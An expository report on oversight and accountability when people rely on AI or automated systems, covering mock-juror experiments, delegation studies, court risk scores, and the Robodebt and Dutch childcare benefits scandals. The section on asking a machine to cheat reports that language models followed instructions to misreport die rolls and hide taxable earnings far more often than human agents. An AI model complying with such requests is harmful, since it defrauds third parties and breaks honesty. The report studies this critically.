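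Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a bleed that an AI system had flagged. In one version, he read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, he read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants thought he had failed in his duty when he read the scan once, compared with 53% when he read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment's version without AI. According to AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, nobody knows whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the system misses the abnormality.

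In Fogliato's study, veterinary radiologists who read the scan before seeing the AI's advice were no better at telling good advice from bad. Because reading the scan first looks more careful, a hospital that adopted the practice could become harder to sue without treating its patients any better.

### The incentive to defer

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers on both radiology studies, told Penn State that these attitudes give radiologists a reason not to disagree with AI, because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". Suppose a system flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and she is right about 98 of them. If she overrules every flag, two patients go without the care they need and can use the flag as evidence against her. If she defers every time, 98 patients get follow-up tests they don't need, but they are unlikely to sue.

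Deferring may still be right when the disease is deadly and the follow-up is cheap and safe, but it is more dangerous when it delays treatment. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that the patient in the vignette received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make a bleed much worse. A stroke patient without a bleed may need that drug within hours, so a radiologist who defers to a false alarm can do serious harm too. Her legal risk is probably lower, since people in Tobia's experiment judged doctors less harshly when the system had advised the harmful treatment.

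Hospitals can weaken this incentive by measuring how often the system errs on their own patients, so that a radiologist's lawyer can present the error rate. They can also have doctors record why they accepted or rejected the system's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, recommends this and says that the system's advice should not itself count as a reason.

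### From mock jurors to real verdicts

The percentages from these experiments do not predict real verdicts. Doctors win most American malpractice trials, but most of Bernstein's participants sided with the patient even when the story involved no AI. Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. The experiments also start with a patient who has been harmed and has sued, so they cannot measure how often AI advice prevents harm or how it affects which patients sue. Most claims settle, although Tobia and colleagues note that lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

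The differences between groups are more informative than the percentages, and deliberation could make them larger. A randomly chosen jury of twelve has about a 56% chance of starting with a majority for the patient if 56% of the public favours the patient, and about a 95% chance if 75% does. The side with the initial majority usually wins, so a moderate change in individual opinion could change many verdicts. But a good expert witness might remove the difference before the jury votes.

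Participants can also blame only the parties that researchers ask about. In the medical experiments, researchers asked about the doctor but never about whether the hospital had bought a poor system or left the radiologist too little time, or whether the developer had set the alarm threshold badly. A high blame rating for the doctor therefore doesn't show that people would blame her more than the organisation she works for.

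### Officials who rely on an algorithm

Critics of government algorithms often worry that officials will use them to avoid blame. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this in two experiments about judges, using three representative American samples. The results did not support their expectations that a judge whose decision turned out badly would receive less blame if he had agreed with an algorithm and more if he had overruled it. Some participants blamed a judge more for agreeing, because they thought he was abdicating responsibility.

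Results from other countries conflict. In an experiment with 1,098 Chinese citizens, participants blamed the authorities less for an administrative error if AI had made it or assisted in it. In an experiment with 2,483 Dutch citizens, participants did not hold public organisations to a lower standard when an algorithm discriminated than when an employee did. Because one experiment was about an administrative error and the other about discrimination, they don't show that Dutch citizens are stricter about algorithms in general than Chinese citizens.

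The official's actual role seems to affect how much responsibility people assign to her. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave 300 adults one of three versions of a legal decision that went wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 when AI had only organised the documents, 4.44 when it had drafted a recommendation that she could change, and 3.87 when she had mainly checked for procedural errors. Her authority and her opportunities to intervene changed together with the AI's role, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The experiment's records are also incomplete. Still, the pattern suggests that people hold a reviewer less responsible when they are told that she had no power over the decision.

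### How responsible overseers feel

Overseers also judge themselves. For *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch ten videos of a delivery drone. At a critical moment, such as the onset of bad weather, participants had up to seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. A simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest. The right action was always available in the first nine videos, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

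Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, even though they prevented more crashes. Having two options rather than six made no significant difference to how responsible participants felt.

However, participants with several options felt more responsible for the last crash even though nobody could have prevented it. An employer could exploit this by giving an overseer a second button that does nothing useful, and she might then accept blame for failures she could not have prevented. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". A better test of whether she can fairly be held accountable for an outcome is whether one of her options would have changed it.

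### Asking a machine to cheat

The best-known experiments on delegation are in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). They used a standard test of honesty in which a participant sees a die roll in private, reports a number and receives that many US cents. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns 35 cents on average, while someone who always reports a six earns 60.

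In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them. Those who delegated gave their instructions in one of three ways:

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported the ten rolls | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Chose example reports that were honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
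| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The researchers' explanation is that people want the money but don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" knows she is asking the machine to misreport, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. People cheated more even when they gave the machine explicit rules than when they reported the rolls themselves, which the researchers had not expected.

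The finding that only 15% were honest exaggerates how many people set out to cheat, because only one of the dial's seven positions, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. A person choosing at random would have a 14% chance of landing on it, and someone who set the dial in the middle may have thought she was being moderate. The researchers partly answered this objection by also analysing the reported die rolls, and their main findings held. The results also held when the researchers changed the dial's labels.

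A second experiment had 801 participants, and those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half delegated, whichever method they were offered, and their honesty rates were much the same as in the first experiment. The vaguer methods didn't attract more people, although the researchers had expected them to.

#### What the agents did

In the third experiment, 390 people wrote ordinary instructions for a human agent and for a machine. They asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and there was no evidence that they asked the machine for more. The 975 people who acted as agents earned more if they followed their instructions.

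Language models followed instructions to cheat fully much more often than human agents did. Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time. In a further experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, which were taxed at 35%, with the tax going to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating.

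Warnings helped, but general ones helped less than an explicit ban on misreporting in that particular task, which worked best. The researchers added this ban to the end of the user's instructions. A company can't easily write such a ban for every task its customers might invent. Köbis and colleagues found GPT-4, the oldest model, easier to restrain than the newer ones.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these compliance rates are weak evidence of what current models would do. The finding about vague goals is less likely to go out of date, because it concerns the person giving the instructions. The human agents' refusals also matter for accountability, because a clerk who refuses to falsify a return may prevent the fraud and can testify about it later. An organisation that replaces her with software loses both protections unless the software refuses such requests and records them.

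Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes a game in which a group must contribute enough money to a common fund or everyone risks losing what they have left. Groups contributed more, and succeeded more often, when the players chose artificial agents to play for them. Players who delegate commit themselves in advance, so they cannot hold back money later if others seem selfish. The agents' behaviour was set before play began, whereas a profit dial leaves open how the agent will pursue profit.

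### Putting objectives on record

People who set objectives for an AI system should have to record them, and the record must describe the system's behaviour. The researchers recorded every dial setting in the experiment, but this did not make participants honest. A log entry such as "profit priority: 6 out of 7" shows who turned the dial, but not that she knew what the system would do as a result.

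In the benefits office from earlier sections, a director might tell an AI agent to recover as much overpaid money as possible. Before the agent starts, she could review 50 decisions it would make under that instruction, including some that cost honest households their income. She could then sign a statement that she accepts them or has changed the instruction. Her position would then be closer to that of the participant who had to write out the rules. If the agent later stopped payments on flimsy evidence, an auditor could compare its decisions with the ones she approved.

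Köbis and colleagues did not test such records. They recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret an instruction. They also want people to be able to refuse to delegate. In the later experiments, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

People can also convey an objective through their choice of agent, without giving an instruction. In another experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A ministry can do something similar when it buys whichever fraud model has recovered the most money elsewhere. The ministry's record would need to include why it chose that model and whether anyone asked how much of the money later went back to people who won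 their appeals.

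## Studies of AI advice in hospitals, courts and public offices

Field studies follow judges, doctors and clerks who use AI advice on real cases, sometimes for years. A common measure in such studies is the override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that a person rejects. It is tempting to treat a low rate as proof of rubber-stamping and a high one as proof of independent judgement, but neither conclusion follows unless the office also knows how often the system is wrong. Suppose that a system makes 1,000 recommendations:

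| | System wrong 20 times | System wrong 300 times |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer rejects 20 (2%) | She may have caught every error | At least 280 errors get through |
| Overseer rejects 300 (30%) | She overturns at least 280 correct recommendations | She may have caught every error |

Even when the AI's error rate is known, the override rate doesn't show whether an overseer is catching the errors. An overseer who rejects 20 recommendations when 20 are wrong may have caught them all, or she may have rejected 20 correct ones and accepted the 20 wrong ones, resulting in 40 bad decisions. The override rate is also a poor measure of the AI's influence, because people often agree with recommendations they would have reached without help.

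### How far advice changes decisions

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that measured how a risk score influenced court officials called commissioners. Soon after an arrest, a commissioner decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail first. Court staff calculated the score, called the Public Safety Assessment, for every case, but gave the commissioner the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The score predicts missed court dates and new crimes from age and criminal record, without using race or gender. A formula then turns it into a recommendation.

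*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. Commissioners who saw the AI recommendation followed it in 75.5% of cases and overrode it in 24.5%. The paper's counts show that commissioners who could not see the recommendation made the same decision in 69.9% of cases. Seeing it therefore raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points, so an auditor who looked only at the override rate could easily overestimate how much commissioners relied on the score.

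Since 2002, Virginia has given judges a risk score for many people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud. If the score is low enough, a ticked box on the sentencing papers recommends a lighter alternative, such as probation instead of jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were much alike apart from the tick. Those with the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges still gave the lighter alternative to fewer than half of the people recommended for it. In Kentucky, where a pretrial score came with a default decision, the median judge overruled the default about two thirds of the time, according to a policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018).

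*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that AI advice has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also barely followed even strong recommendations. In the mammography experiment, by contrast, wrong advice misled inexperienced radiologists four times out of five. Judges may be harder to sway because they also hear from people. In Dane County, commissioners had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the arrested person's job, family or record.

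### Whether people reject the right recommendations

It is hard to tell whether the score improved the commissioners' decisions, because nobody can observe what a person who had to post bail would have done if released on a signature instead. Random assignment partly solves this problem, because the groups with and without the score should contain about the same share of people who would commit a crime if released on a signature. If the score helped commissioners identify these people, the group with the score should have fewer of them among those released.

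Commissioners released 705 people on a signature bond without seeing the score and 705 after seeing it, out of groups of almost equal size. In the data that Imai and colleagues used, 211 of the first 705 committed a new crime, as did 202 of the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that commissioners did not necessarily choose the right recommendations to override.

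Decisions based on the score alone would have been worse than the commissioners' decisions, mainly because they would have required bail from more people who would not have committed a new crime. The commissioners clearly did better if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new crime. Below that ratio, the result is ambiguous, and the score did not do better at any weighting the researchers tried. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, also did worse than the commissioners, though this is weak evidence about current models.

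These findings clash with the combined laboratory results described earlier, in which people who were better than the AI tended to gain from working with it. The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), offers two likely reasons. It found that the score did not separate risky people from safe ones very well, since those with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. It also estimated that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested. If that estimate is right, even a perfect score could not have helped much, because bail decisions made little difference to crime.

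The full trial found larger changes for some groups. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, commissioners released 45% on a signature when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. Most of the difference came from people who had to deposit up to $500 instead. Yet the rate of new crime across the whole trial was 28% with the score and 27% without it. Griffin and colleagues conclude that the score caused no harm, though having to deposit money may itself have harmed some people.

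Virginia's judges, by contrast, often had a principled reason to reject the score. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher risk scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the state adopted the score, young defendants' chance of prison or jail rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. The judges also had to consider how much punishment a 19-year-old deserves, which the score was never meant to measure. An evaluation based only on reoffending would leave this out and count many of their overrides as mistakes.

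The state had hoped to send fewer nonviolent offenders to prison without increasing crime. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration in the version of their study published in 2024. If judges had strictly followed the advice, incarceration would have fallen, but young people would have received longer sentences. The legislature could have decided whether that trade-off was acceptable, but it left the choice to individual judges, who made it case by case.

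Racial gaps did not grow detectably across the state, but they did grow in the courts where the score had most influence, partly because judges used their discretion more leniently for white defendants with high scores than for Black defendants with the same scores. This fits the Dutch experiment in which citizens more readily accepted a bad prediction about a teacher from a minority. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, which also found signs of discrimination against Black offenders, as well as markedly less jail time for low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac found less jail time for low-risk offenders too, but in their data harsher sentences for people with higher scores cancelled out the reduction.

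Judges may also value advice because it protects them from blame. A separate Virginia score for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences fell overall after its introduction. Many judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that they suffer more if they release someone who reoffends than if they jail someone who would not have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency. It may protect judges less than they think, since participants in Ozer and colleagues' experiments did not blame a judge less for agreeing with an algorithm.

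### When disagreeing takes more work

A Virginia judge could ignore the ticked box without explaining why, because the normal sentencing range was still available. Clerks in Poland's job centres, by contrast, had to do extra work if they disagreed with the computer. From 2014, a program there sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third, which reduced their chances of assistance.

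Clerks could in theory change a profile, but *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that the software recorded each change and the clerk was supposed to type a justification. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported that clerks changed fewer than one profile in a hundred.

This was not because they trusted the program. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch. In a laboratory, a clerk who accepts a wrong profile would count as a case of automation bias. At work, she may know that it is wrong and have no time to write the justification. Skitka's students checked more carefully when they had to answer for their accuracy, whereas the Polish clerks had to answer mainly for disagreeing. (Judges also have more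 authority than clerks, so the paperwork probably doesn't explain the whole difference between Virginia and Poland.)

The override rate also did not reflect what happened before the program produced a profile. HIIG notes that unemployed people tried to game the system. Someone who learns which answers lead to more help can change her profile without a clerk overriding the program. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the scheme to the Constitutional Court, objecting that parliament should have specified in law which data the scheme could use. The government decided to scrap it.

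The time a reviewer spends on each case can be more informative than the override rate. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors signed off on the denials after a program checked each test or treatment against the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. At that pace, 300,000 requests take about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

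Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine procedures and that patients had already received the care in question. Lawsuits followed. Nobody can assess a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures provided no check on the list, whatever its merits. Experiments on automation bias study a different problem, which is why people overlook errors in cases they have examined.

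### What long use does to skill

Besides time, overseers need the skill to judge a case without the system. A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* suggests that they can lose some of that skill. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the researchers examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four medical centres, some before the centres adopted an AI tool for spotting growths and some after.

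The main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. It fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education publisher. At the lower rate, doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examinations, with a plausible range of 16 to 105. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspects overreliance on AI partly caused it.

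The study does not prove this, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients might explain some of the fall. The study also involved only one AI system and measured only what the doctors found without it, so patients whose doctors did use the tool may still have been better off. Another study, by Okumura and colleagues, provides evidence against deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study, calls its results a reassuring signal for AI-assisted colonoscopy.

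A laboratory session of an hour or two cannot detect this kind of skill loss. If the loss is real, it weakens the reassuring laboratory finding that experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than beginners did. A doctor who always works with AI may have decades of experience and still be out of practice at working without it. Hospitals can guard against this by scheduling regular sessions without the tool and measuring what doctors find, as experts quoted by The Decoder recommend. Hospitals that rely on doctors to catch the system's mistakes have little excuse not to do this.

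### Errors that nobody records

Councils in the United Kingdom use AI in ways that produce no override rate. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity-sector professionals between June and August 2025, many of them about services for children with special educational needs and disabilities. One participant described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different", and the participant said the person concerned might not have received the right care plan if the social worker had not read it.

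The social worker could catch the mistake by comparing the summary with the assessment. A manager who approves a care plan after reading only the summary has no such check. The story is also second-hand, and one error that somebody noticed is no guide to how many wrong summaries went into files unnoticed. Participants told the researchers that councils rarely discuss error rates or near-misses when they talk about AI.

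Councils often don't know when staff have used AI. Participants said that colleagues secretly pasted case notes into public chatbots, and one said that more than a thousand users a month reached ChatGPT from a council's network. Another described a council's responsible AI policy as long, full of jargon and "buried somewhere". Some participants thought that excessive caution made the problem worse, because staff without an approved tool find their own.

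Some harms become visible only when documents are compared. English law requires an individual plan for each child with significant special needs, and a participant said parents' greatest fear is that "all the plans will start looking the same". A caseworker who approves plans one at a time could easily miss the similarity.

Participants also described a "liability mismatch" between the people formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or ability to act. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, although the interviews include no case of someone taking the blame for a system's failure. Lyu and colleagues describe their findings as illustrative rather than representative. Seventeen interviews can show that some councils have these problems, but not how common they are.

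### Why the findings do not carry over to agents

The systems in these studies have little in common beyond the label "AI". Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, divide public-sector systems into five classes according to what officials and citizens can do with them, such as inspect their rules or contest their decisions. The systems in the field studies fit into these classes roughly as follows:

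| Class | Where its behaviour comes from | Example in the field studies |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Rules that people wrote | Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses |
| Glass-box | Rules learned from data, which experts can inspect | The risk scores in Dane County and Virginia |
| Black-box | Rules learned from data, which even experts cannot properly inspect | The colonoscopy tool |
| General-purpose | Broad training, usually by an outside company, for many tasks | The Copilot summary |
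| Agentic | A general-purpose model that takes actions over many steps | None |

A judge who distrusts the Virginia score can look up how many points it gave for each fact, but a social worker cannot check a Copilot summary this way. She can ask the model how it produced the summary, but its answer may be wrong, and a fluent paragraph may persuade her more than a number would. The courts' modest override results are therefore a poor guide to how officials will treat advice from language models.

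Researchers often ignore these differences. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 frequently cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. They could not tell what kind of system 55% of the papers had studied, and 41% of the papers drew conclusions that went beyond the kind of system they had evidence about. None studied an AI agent. Selecting papers by citations favours older work, so the sample may have missed some recent studies, but there is still very little field evidence on agents in government. The typology's example is Bürokratt, an Estonian government chatbot that is still being upgraded to query public databases and eventually coordinate other agencies' agents.

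The earlier findings are difficult to apply to agents, mainly because they all concern a person who can look at an output before acting on it. The commissioner reads the recommendation and then sets bail. The welfare-office agent described earlier, however, can suspend a payment and write to the claimant before a caseworker sees anything. The caseworker can reject the letter, but the payment has already stopped. An override rate cannot describe her work, because the agent never made a recommendation for her to accept or reject.

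Small error rates also accumulate. If an agent takes 20 steps on each case and gets each step right 99% of the time, about 18 cases in 100 will contain at least one mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent and the agent doesn't correct them. The final letter may look reasonable even if the agent matched the claimant with somebody else's bank account at the third step.

Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that people must monitor agents while they run and be able to intervene, instead of evaluating each output afterwards. The experiments and field studies give some reason to worry about this, because people miss rare errors and may lose skills they seldom use. But nobody knows whether an official who watches a hundred agents at once will behave like a student in a flight simulator, a Virginia judge or a Polish clerk. To find out, researchers would have to record how often officials stopped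 an agent, what it had done by then, and how much of that they could undo.

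## Public inquiries into automated government decisions

Public inquiries can often find out why a government adopted an automated system, or kept it after people complained, because they can compel ministers and officials to hand over documents and testify. Field studies seldom show this, since they measure what officials do with a system's output. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported on an Australian welfare scheme in 2023, obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. Dutch MPs questioned ministers and officials under oath about a scandal over childcare benefits. The grading of English school leavers in 2020 received a shorter review, mainly from a parliamentary committee and the Office for Statistics Regulation.

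### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process to recover supposed benefit overpayments. Its officials devised the scheme when the government wanted savings and Scott Morrison, the new social services minister, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

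#### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they are short of work. The tax office often had only a yearly total from each employer. The department's system divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

In an invented example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. A student works for half the year, earning $2,000 a fortnight, and claims no benefit. She then has no work for 13 fortnights, truthfully declares no income and receives the full benefit. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the system averages to $1,000 a fortnight.

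| Each fortnight without work | In fact | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $100 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $400 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to $5,200, and robodebt's 10% penalty raises it to $5,720. Income averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that it is especially bad for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

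According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), staff had averaged incomes long before Robodebt, but as a last resort, after looking for better evidence of what a person had earned. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand. Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and used averaging without first looking for that evidence. If people did not answer the department's letter, or could not disprove its figure, the system raised a debt.

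Many people had little chance of disproving their debts. The debts went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and some letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

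Robodebt's central step was simple division and involved no machine learning, although Constantino (2025) calls Robodebt an AI system in *Accountable AI*.

#### Approval and warnings

Human Services paid the benefits and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and legislation. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. On 20 February 2015, Morrison signed a document in which officials told him that the scheme would need new legislation. Less than five weeks later, a cabinet committee approved a proposal that left out averaging and included an assurance that no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services staff by telling them that the revised scheme would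 not use averaging.

The two inquiries disagree about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. The anti-corruption investigators accepted that he had relied on his department, as ministers had to. The scheme was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission, and department heads had vouched for their accuracy. The investigators thought that if he had asked, his officials would probably have replied that they now understood better how the scheme complied with the law. AAP's *Grossly disappointing* reports that Morrison welcomed the investigators' finding and blamed the departments' advice.

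The bodies disagreed partly because they had to answer different questions. The anti-corruption investigators were looking for dishonesty, and they said explicitly that a minister may have to answer for his department's failings without being personally at fault. But their guess about the reply the minister would have received is a poor excuse for his not asking. If he had asked in writing, an official would have had to justify the change in legal advice, and later investigators could have read the answer.

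By January 2017 the newspapers were full of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the national body for welfare charities had written to the minister explaining why averaging produced them. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Several bodies could have forced the issue:

- **The Ombudsman** investigated in early 2017. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled his office, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. He reported that the debts were accurate on the available information, and ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.
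- **The Administrative Appeals Tribunal** cancelled a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services corrected those cases and went on averaging everyone else's income. It helped that the tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level.
- **An outside law firm** advised in August 2018 that averaging was unlawful. The departments left the advice as a draft and did not act on it.

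In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income, after two people took their cases to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt.

#### Who paid

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid about A$112 million in a class action settlement in 2021. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide, a minister recalled in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

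Documents from the inquiry allowed the claimants to reopen the class action and allege misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The government agreed to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which Beach, a Federal Court judge, approved in June 2026. This includes A$475 million for compensation, from which A$35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation. Beach did not have to decide whether the officials had committed misfeasance. He thought it would have been hard to prove, though easier for the period after the start of 2017. He had little doubt that the government would be liable if the officials had committed it.

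About 125,000 people registered, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (The New Daily, 2026). Most can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, under which they can receive up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects the fixed payments to be complete by March 2027 and the individual ones to begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. Garbutt-Young puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than the whole budget package was supposed to save.

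#### What happened to the officials

The Australian Public Service Commission examined the conduct of 16 current and former officials. It found that 12 of them had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times, Ransley reports in *Kathryn Campbell among 12 public servants found to have breached the code*. The 12 included Campbell and Renée Leon, both former heads of Human Services. Neither could be punished because both had left the public service, according to Information Age's *Failure of government*. Four people who still worked there received sanctions such as fines, demotions and reprimands, SBS's *News in Brief* reports.

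The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. In 2024 the anti-corruption commission decided to take no action. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy commissioner reopened the case. In March 2026 she found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared Morrison, Campbell and two other officials. Nobody will be prosecuted as a result, because a criminal court could not admit the key statements investigators had obtained. Witnesses at the anti-corruption commission's hearings must answer questions, which helps establish what happened but can leave prosecutors without usable evidence.

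In 2017, Felicity de Somerville found that the government had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising", according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. One would let the public service make disciplinary findings against people who have left it. Another, which the government had implemented by February 2026, requires officials to attach to a budget proposal any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation. This requirement would have put the 2014 advice in front of Cabinet. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes.

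### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the amount later. In 2013, after reports that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits, parliament demanded a tougher approach to fraud. Prime Minister Mark Rutte chaired a ministerial committee on fraud, and the tax authority expected its extra anti-fraud work to pay for itself.

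That year the Dutch tax authority began using a risk model that, unlike Robodebt, learned from data. The model scored benefit applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials received no explanation of why the model had flagged a family. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory and unlawful, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

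The model could make parents more likely to be investigated, but a legal rule made those investigations financially ruinous. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the entire year's benefit. For example, if childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €11,000, and the parents could prove only €900 of their €1,000 share, the tax authority would reclaim all €11,000, whereas a proportionate rule would reclaim about €92. The tax authority often refused payment plans because it considered the parents cheats. Fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups, including about 300 families who used one childcare agency in Eindhoven.

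In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had wronged the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow the advice, which became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the national ombudsman also criticised the treatment of the same families. Parents who appealed usually lost, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In Australia, by contrast, tribunal members had rejected averaging in individual cases.

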